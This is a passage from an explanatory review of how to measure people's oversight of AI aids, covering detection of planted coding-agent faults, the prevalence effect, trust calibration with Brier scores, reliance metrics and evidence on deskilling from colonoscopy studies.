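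Participants had to pass the checks before they handed in their work, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8%). Before the second round they saw how their first three solutions had done, and they then fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). They did extra checking in roughly 92% of these tasks, about equally often in both rounds, but were more likely to recognise the fault in the second.

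The results varied widely with the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one booking, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 fixed that fault. The researchers hadn't noticed such a large difference in difficulty when they piloted the tasks. A test with only the refund fault would have made the participants look like careful reviewers.

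After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the silent defect, and seeing their first-round results hardly changed this. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

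Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also typed for a smaller share of the time, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Smart glasses tracked participants' eyes, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all participants, those who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed another, some eye-tracking differences disappeared and one reversed, so the differences may have been between people rather than between careful and careless checking. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

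Participants seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

Another reason for doubt is that participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, their fix rate should return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. The low figure may be due largely to chance or to the particular six people.

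### Rare errors are easier to miss

Two thirds of the agent's solutions in that experiment were faulty, far more than most teams would tolerate. This matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. They planted cases in a clinic, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Every cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

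The radiologists seem to have changed mostly in how readily they objected. The signal detection formulas give a criterion (c) of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so they needed less evidence to object in the laboratory. Their sensitivity (d') was also higher there, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic, but that could be chance because the clinic had only 50 cases of each kind. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readings had no consequences for patients. That might make people less careful, which would work against the result.

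Laboratory searches show the effect more clearly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people's miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, searchers also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

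A test with many planted errors will tend to overstate what people catch at work. To correct for this, a team can plant errors at close to their natural rate and spread the test over more people or more months. If that is impractical, it can test at two rates, such as one error in five changes and one in 50, to see how much the rate matters. Needing more evidence before objecting when errors are rare is not in itself complacency or automation bias, because the best threshold for objecting also rises as errors become rarer.

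### Planted errors change the people they measure

Frequent planted errors can also improve performance in the rest of the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among many Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays.

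The improvement did not extend to a target that the researchers never planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had met most often, which may explain the difference. Students improved even without being told whether they had found a planted target, so the improvement probably came from the impression that such targets were common.

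If a software team plants only access-control faults, its reviewers may learn to look for those. Their scores would rise, but they would be no better at spotting a billing error. Rotating several kinds of fault helps, and so does holding one kind back to plant only at the end. A team that mainly wants to catch more errors should also compare planting with the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what screening each case twice achieved.

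The earlier experiments with AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, showed that seeing the aid fail can make people check its later output more thoroughly. This is often called the first-failure effect, because the first failure comes when people least expect it. Planted errors have the same effect whenever a reviewer finds one or learns that they missed one. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* failed a first-round task after expecting to pass all three, suspected "a trap", and checked more thoroughly from then on.

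A reviewer's response to the first planted error is therefore the best evidence of how they normally work, but each reviewer can provide it only once, so an estimate based on 100 first encounters needs 100 reviewers. Smaller teams can report first encounters separately from later ones and withhold the results until the test ends. Reviewers then get no feedback in the meantime, and withholding results doesn't fully solve the problem because people who find an error know that they have found it.

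### Testing people without telling them when

A test that reviewers know about in detail will not show how they normally work, but testing them in secret can be unfair, especially if the results affect their jobs. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately faulty changes without telling the reviewers.

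People can agree to a test without knowing when it will happen. All 14 radiologists in the clinic study gave written consent, and an ethics board approved the plan. Nobody told them which cases were planted until they tried to file an abnormal report on one. Airport officers also know that their screens sometimes show false threats. A software team could announce that it will plant faults during the coming year, explain who will see the scores, and promise not to use them for pay or dismissal. The announcement may make reviewers more careful for a while, so the team should ignore the first few weeks of results.

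### Why a miss does not identify its cause

When a reviewer approves a planted fault, the score is one miss, whether the cause was complacency, automation bias, miscalibrated trust or deskilling.

Detailed records of what people did can narrow the possibilities. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task with a silent defect. Participants left the defect unfixed in 43 tasks, which divide as follows.

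| What the participant did | Tasks | Explanations that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | Checked too little, or thought the agent needed no further checking |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 | Checked too little, trusted the agent too much, or could not think of a better test |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the fault | 5 | Lacked the skill to see where the risk lay, or guessed wrong |
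| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 | Discounted the evidence, did not take it in, or could not interpret it |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it properly | 4 | Lacked the skill or time to repair it |

The last group did not overrely in the usual sense, because they knew the agent was wrong. In the other rows, at least two explanations fit equally well. Lack of skill isn't necessarily deskilling. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but a beginner who could never find such defects hasn't lost that skill by using an AI agent.

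## Trust calibration: whether belief in the aid matches its reliability

Some of the programmers who missed an agent's hidden faults may have stopped checking because they thought its code was almost certainly right. An evaluator can't confirm this from their logs, because a programmer who was tired or couldn't think of a better test would have left much the same record. The evaluator has to ask people how reliable they think the aid is, then compare their answers with how often it is right.

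Trust calibration is the match between a person's belief in an aid and the aid's reliability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call it overtrust when a person's trust exceeds what the aid can do, and distrust when it falls short. In their account, a person's beliefs about an aid shape an attitude of trust, which leads to an intention to rely on the aid. Whether the person then relies on it also depends on circumstances, so wrong beliefs and wrong actions can each occur without the other.

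Suppose a reviewer thinks the coding agent gets 99 changes in 100 right when it actually gets 90 right. The team requires reviewers to read every changed line and run their own test before approving a change. This reviewer thinks the rule is a waste of time but follows it properly. They overtrust the agent without overrelying on it, and neither their log nor their accepted-error rate would reveal the mistaken belief. The belief would start to affect their reviews if the team dropped the rule.

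Another reviewer correctly estimates that 90% of the agent's changes are sound but, like the overloaded reviewer in the section on complacency, has to approve 28 changes a day without reading them. On average, nearly three of these are faulty and end up in the program. The reviewer already knows this, so telling them the agent's true error rate would not change the outcome.

Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it but still not rely on it, because they don't have time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

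### Right on average and right case by case

Lee and See define calibration as the overall match between trust and capability, and resolution as how much trust changes when capability does. If a team replaces an agent that gets 70% of changes right with one that gets 95% right, and a reviewer's estimate of the agent's accuracy rises only from 82% to 84%, the reviewer's trust has poor resolution.

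Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the aid or particular times. A reviewer whose trust has high functional specificity may trust the agent's page layouts but not its access-control code. High temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the aid's reliability. Without it, officers whose trust in a satellite receiver is right for the average voyage will trust it too much while its antenna is disconnected, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

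These differences matter most when people can check only part of the work. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 changes right. Before reading each change, two reviewers, Nina and Omar, estimate how likely it is to be correct. Nina says 90% every time. Omar has noticed that the agent makes more mistakes with access control, so he says 98% for the 80 changes that don't involve it and 58% for the 20 that do. His estimates are right on average within each group.

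Nina and Omar are both well calibrated. But if each has time to read only 20 changes, Nina has no reason to prefer one change to another, and if she picks at random she can expect to read two of the ten faulty ones. Omar reads the 20 he doubts, which on average include 8.4 of the ten.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects this difference. It is the average, across all changes, of the squared gap between the stated probability that a change is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the change was correct and 0 if it was faulty. Lower scores are better.

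Nina: 0.90 × 0.10² + 0.10 × 0.90² = 0.090

Omar: 0.80 × (0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98²) + 0.20 × (0.58 × 0.42² + 0.42 × 0.58²) = 0.064

Squaring the gaps gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly. Without squaring, someone who believed each change was 90% likely to be correct would expect a smaller average gap from saying 100% (0.10) than from saying 90% (0.18). With squaring, their best answer is 90%.

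A single Brier score can still mislead. A reviewer who says 99% every time, and so expects one fault where there are ten, scores 0.098, which is hardly worse than Nina. A reviewer who says 100% for the 80 easy changes and 78% for the 20 difficult ones overtrusts the agent in both groups, yet scores 0.073 and beats Nina, whose calibration is perfect. It is better to report the parts of the score:

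Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is the aid's share of correct outputs multiplied by its share of wrong ones, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When changes are grouped by stated probability, the calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its share of correct changes. Resolution, in the statistical sense, is the average squared difference between each group's share of correct changes and the overall share. Omar has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of 0.026. The reviewer who said 100% and 78% has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.008, which shows overtrust.

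### Asking people what they believe

Most studies that ask about trust use a questionnaire. The best known is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The statements cover more than accuracy because trust has several bases, which Lee and See list as performance (what the aid does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

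Twelve questions are too many to ask after every decision. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the full scale and reduced it to three statements, which cover whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and think they can trust it. In one of their studies, participants read a short story about an assistant that recommends phone plans. The average score on the short scale was 5.22 when the assistant's last recommendation was good, and 2.66 when it had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. On the full scale, the averages were 5.05 and 3.45.

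Scores on both versions predicted whether participants said they would follow the assistant's recommendations. But the participants had only read about the assistant, and McGrath and colleagues did not test whether people do what they say they would. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425).

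These scales can show that one person trusts an aid more than another does, or that trust fell after a failure, but not whether the trust is justified, because 5.2 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a trust score of 5 might be justified for choosing phone plans, and a 2 for flying an aircraft.

Percentages avoid this problem because an evaluator can compare them with a count. On one of the scales in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to such measures, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. A code reviewer could similarly estimate what share of the agent's changes are correct, and also give the probability that each one is correct. The overall estimate can reveal general overtrust, but only the separate probabilities can show whether the reviewer knows which changes to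 doubt.

A reviewer's estimate of the probability that a change is safe reflects their trust in the agent if they have seen only the agent's description. Once they have read the code, their estimate also reflects what they found and how well they understood it. A reviewer who has lost the skill to see a fault may call the change 99% safe even if they started with an accurate view of the agent. It is therefore worth asking for an estimate at both points, although being asked may prompt some people to check more carefully.

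Scoring the answers requires knowing which changes were faulty, which is difficult if some faults are never discovered. Planting faults solves that problem but raises the fault rate. Suppose 2% of the agent's ordinary changes are faulty and a reviewer correctly says that 98% are sound. In a test where 20% of the changes contain planted faults, the same answer looks like severe overtrust. The evaluator has to tell reviewers about the higher rate, plant so few faults that the rate barely changes, or score calibration on ordinary work whose outcomes are known.

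### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Many researchers measure behaviour instead of asking about beliefs. The simplest measures are the accepted-error rate and its counterpart for underreliance, the share of correct advice that people reject. Some studies also report how often people's final answers agree with the aid, or how often they switch to its answer after an initial disagreement, but both of these figures count good and bad advice together.

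*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both trust and reliance. Its participants included medical doctors, who diagnosed written cases. Participants answered each question alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was correct. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

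The association is strong, but Srinivasan and Thomason didn't assign trust levels at random, so some of it may come from differences between the doctors. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may both trust the AI more and follow it more often. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's interactions alone, but none of their methods accurately predicted when it would be high or low. Evaluators will therefore usually have to ask people how much they trust the aid.

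To separate the effect of advice from mistakes people would have made anyway, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, start from the person's first answer and use two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

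The second ratio is one minus the switch-to-wrong rate from the section on automation bias. Both ratios leave out cases where the first answer agreed with the advice. If a doctor's first answer, the aid's advice and the doctor's final answer are all "cyst", nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the aid.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept correct answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its classification, participants switched to correct advice more often, 38.9% of the time. They kept correct answers slightly less often, 69.5% of the time, but chance could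 explain that drop.

Participants kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched to correct advice at almost the same rate, 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was. With explanations, they switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they may have become a little better at telling good advice from bad.

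The ratios therefore need to be read side by side. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only highlighted features of the case. But people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Combining the ratios into one score would have hidden this.

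An overall score can also rise without any improvement in judgement, because if an aid is usually right, people can score higher by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that their effect on how often people followed the AI depended on whether the AI was right.

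The ideal value of both ratios is 1, but people may be unable to reach it. The doctor in the section on automation bias, whose best strategy was to follow a more accurate aid whenever they disagreed, would have a relative self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell random errors apart, but the ratios don't show how much better a person could have done.

### Relying too much, or relying in the wrong cases

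Counting errors can suggest overreliance even when a person would have made fewer mistakes by relying on the aid more. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person accepts all ten of its errors but also rejects five of its correct answers. Ten of their 15 mistakes come from accepting the aid's errors, but they would have made only those ten if they had followed it every time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as how often they choose the aid's answer when it differs from their own first answer. Their method has five steps.

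1. Work out the score from always following the aid and the score from always keeping the person's first answer. The better of the two is the rational baseline.
2. Work out the score of someone who sees each case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always chooses the better bet. This is the rational benchmark. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person with the aid can add.
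3. Measure the person's actual score and reliance level.
4. Work out the best possible score at that same reliance level, by following the aid just as often but in the cases where doing so helps most.
5. Split the shortfall. The distance from the rational benchmark down to the score in step 4 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. The distance from there down to the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

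As a small example, take 100 scans on which a doctor and an aid disagree and exactly one of them is right. On 60 clear scans, the aid is right 90% of the time. On 40 blurred scans, it is right only 30% of the time. The doctor follows the aid on 50 of the clear scans and 20 of the blurred ones, a reliance level of 70%. (Scans on which they agree would add the same amount to every score.)

| Policy | Clear scans where the aid's answer wins | Blurred scans where the aid's answer wins | Expected correct answers |
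|---|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (always follow the aid) | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 66 |
| Rational benchmark | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 82 |
| Best use of a 70% reliance level | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 78 |
| The doctor | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 66 |

Combining the doctor's judgement with the aid's could add 16 correct answers to the baseline, but this doctor gains none of them. The doctor loses four by following the aid 70% of the time instead of the ideal 60%, and the other 12 by following it on the wrong scans.

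The doctor overrelies on the aid, since 70% is above the ideal level, but a general warning to trust it less could do harm. If the doctor then rejected ten of the 70 answers they now accept, chosen at random, their expected score would fall from 66 to about 61, because the aid is right on 73% of those 70 scans. If the ten rejected answers were all on blurred scans, the score would rise to 70. The doctor needs to know that the aid does badly on blurred scans.

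Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

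In another reanalysis, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone. In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped them rely on the AI about as often as they should, but not to choose the right cases for doing so.

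The benchmark is hard to calculate when each case appears only once, as with hotel reviews, because nobody can observe how often the aid is right on a given case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes in the data, which makes the benchmark too high. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the aid's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value between the two.

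A discrimination loss doesn't show what the person believed. The doctor in the example may not know that the aid does badly on blurred scans. Or they may know this but be too rushed to notice which scans are blurred, or misjudge their own ability to read them.

### Two concepts, one measurement

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers define trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment makes an AI more or less trustworthy and records how often people follow it. Researchers have used the number of times people agree with an AI as evidence about both concepts.

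The two code reviewers at the start of this section show why this is a mistake. If we judge them by what they approve, the reviewer who follows the team's rule appears to have a sound view of the agent and the overloaded reviewer appears to trust it too much, but both conclusions are wrong. An evaluator can simply ask for probabilities and record decisions separately. Many studies already collect similar data. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, eight of the 22 experiments asked how confident people were in their decisions, and five used a Trust in Automation questionnaire. But Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

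Benk and Sokol also object, more fundamentally, that calibration makes sense only if somebody can say whether the aid was right, and in many real decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker at a fork in fog who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for the choice. Benk and Sokol think Guo and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it requires known goals and a fixed set of options.

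This is a good reason not to treat calibration as a general measure of decision quality, but it is a weaker objection to using calibration to study overreliance where there are clear errors. Whether a dismissed employee can still open files has a definite answer, so a reviewer's 98% estimate can be checked against it. But the decision to store permissions in memory at all depends on how the team values speed against risk, and it can't be judged with a Brier score. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

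### Knowing one's own ability

To decide whether to follow an aid, people need to estimate their own accuracy as well as the aid's. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and correctly believes that an aid is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible diagnoses, the aid is right in 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%, of their disagreements, so the doctor should usually keep their own answer. But if the doctor thinks they are right only 60% of the time, they will expect the aid to be right in 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%, of disagreements. They will then follow the aid and overrely on it, even though their estimate of its accuracy is correct.

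Overestimating their own competence leads people to reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links this overestimation to less appropriate reliance on AI systems. To diagnose miscalibrated trust, an evaluator therefore needs two sets of probabilities, one for the aid's answers and one for the person's own, and can score both the same way.

Using AI seems to make people worse at judging their own performance. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support, and confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked without any. People who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who had help with both memory and judgement became underconfident, so correcting only for overconfidence would not suit everyone.

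*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found further reports that people who use AI heavily monitor themselves less well and mistake information from the system for their own knowledge.

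People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use AI on each of four tasks. They used it significantly more often than people had predicted, even on simple tasks, where it saved no measurable time or effort. A reviewer who says they rarely rely on the agent may be sincerely mistaken, so asking about past reliance can't replace logging it.

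People's own ratings are also a poor guide to how good they are with AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared self-ratings of AI knowledge with test scores, and found an average correlation of only 0.055. All three studies came from one research programme, and they tested general knowledge about AI rather than the ability to catch its mistakes. Even so, a team that assigns its riskiest reviews to whoever feels most competent has little assurance that it has chosen well.

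People may be worst at judging how well they work without the aid, because those who always use it get no feedback on how they would do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study of students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model. They did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise that their performance had declined.

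## Deskilling: what people can still do without the aid

The direct way to find out what people can do without an aid is to take it away, give them comparable cases and score the results.

Deskilling is a decline in skill caused by using the aid, so an evaluator has to compare people's unaided performance both with how they did before they had the aid and with how they would be doing now if they had never used it. Suppose a team of code reviewers caught 80% of faults in an unaided test before it started using a coding agent, and 65% in another unaided test two years later. If a similar team without an agent fell from 80% to 75% over the same period because the program became more complicated, the agent accounts for about 10 of the 15 lost points.

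The usual explanation for deskilling is lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* describes one family of accounts in which a machine takes over a task and the skill weakens because people seldom use it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* likewise defines deskilling as a loss of competence clinicians already had, but lists automation bias among its mechanisms. People who defer to an aid may well lose skill over time because they practice less. But a doctor who defers to an aid's wrong diagnosis on Monday may still have the skill to make the right one alone on Tuesday.

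### Poor unaided work without a loss of skill

Beginners may never have had the skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that ultrasound trainees who train only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. People who lost the skill and people who never had it both miss faults, but those who lost it may need only a refresher instead of the whole course. An unaided test at the start of the job would distinguish the two groups. People who improve with an aid, but less than they would have without it, have missed some learning rather than lost a skill.

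People can also score poorly without the aid because they give up sooner. A reviewer used to getting answers in seconds may abandon a difficult change after two minutes and score the same as someone who can't find the fault. To distinguish the two, an evaluator can record how long people spend on each case and offer some of them a reward for correct answers. If scores recover with the reward, people probably still had the skill.

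Gan and Gan also distinguish losing a skill from losing track of the current situation. If the agent goes offline halfway through a week-long reorganisation of the program, the reviewer may not know which files it has already changed. Half an hour of reading would solve that problem but wouldn't restore a lost skill. Researchers can separate the two by testing people on self-contained cases or by briefing them first.

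Finally, a job may stop needing a skill. In their letter to a medical journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on other things. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

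That exception covers most of what a reviewer does. A team may reasonably let people forget how to lay out a web page by hand, but those people still need to recognise a permissions fault when the agent makes one, even if the agent is never offline. A team should therefore decide which unaided skills the job still requires before it tests anyone. Otherwise it may report unimportant losses and miss important ones.

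### Stronger and weaker designs

Studies of deskilling range from asking people whether they are worried to testing them repeatedly without the aid.

| Design | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Whether people think they are losing skills | Worry without any loss, or a loss that nobody has noticed |
| Records from before and after the aid arrived | Whether unaided results fell | Different cases, a heavier workload, the season, or anything else that changed |
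| Comparison with people who did not use the aid | Whether users lost more than non-users | Other differences between the two groups |
| Random assignment to the aid, then one unaided test | Whether using the aid made later unaided results worse | Less learning or less effort, instead of a lost skill |
| Random assignment, with unaided tests before the aid arrives and over the following months | Whether a skill that people already had declines, and how fast | Less effort on test days, or people dropping out |

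Surveys are the easiest way to look for deskilling. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Those figures measure concern rather than skill loss, and someone who has lost a skill without noticing would say they aren't worried.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI is the colonoscopy study that van de Sande and colleagues were responding to. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

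*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The earlier examinations came from the three months before the system arrived, and the comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction.

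The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Only four had a higher detection rate afterwards.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections. The study included only 19 endoscopists, the patients differed between the two periods, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and the secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly.

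The known differences between patients don't explain much. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after AI arrived compared with before from 0.70 to 0.69. (The odds are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, so a ratio below 1 means a decline.) However, Budzyń and colleagues didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients, and no adjustment can correct for that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the season may have mattered, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

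The missing withdrawal times are a more serious problem. Doctors inspect the bowel as they withdraw the camera, so they can miss growths if they hurry. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the doctors worked faster as a result, detection could have fallen even if the centres had never installed AI.

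The objection about secondary measures is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%. The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion, but the average number is a noisier measure, and its fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a 20% fall.

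When the same endoscopists used AI in the second period, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced, though chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI was helping doctors whose own detection had got worse. The same figures could arise if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors were rushed and AI partly compensated.

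Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think people who get used to such a system may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which is a change in effort and attention. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. It seems just as unlikely that using AI on some days for a few months would remove a skill they had built up over an average of nearly 28 years. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

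### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

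| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely. But the Polish estimate has its own interval (0.53 to 0.89), and both studies are compatible with a loss of 11% to 24% in the odds of finding a growth. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

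The studies also tested doctors at different points in their use of AI. In Poland, doctors did examinations without AI during the same months in which they used it on other days, while in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. An effect that goes away quickly is more likely to come from changed attention than from lost skill. But the Norwegian doctors did most of their final examinations after some practice without AI, and that practice could have restored a lost skill. The first few examinations after the AI was removed would be the most informative, but there were too few per doctor to calculate a reliable rate.

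The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but they were still learning during a trial that lasted well over a year. The trial had no comparison group, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

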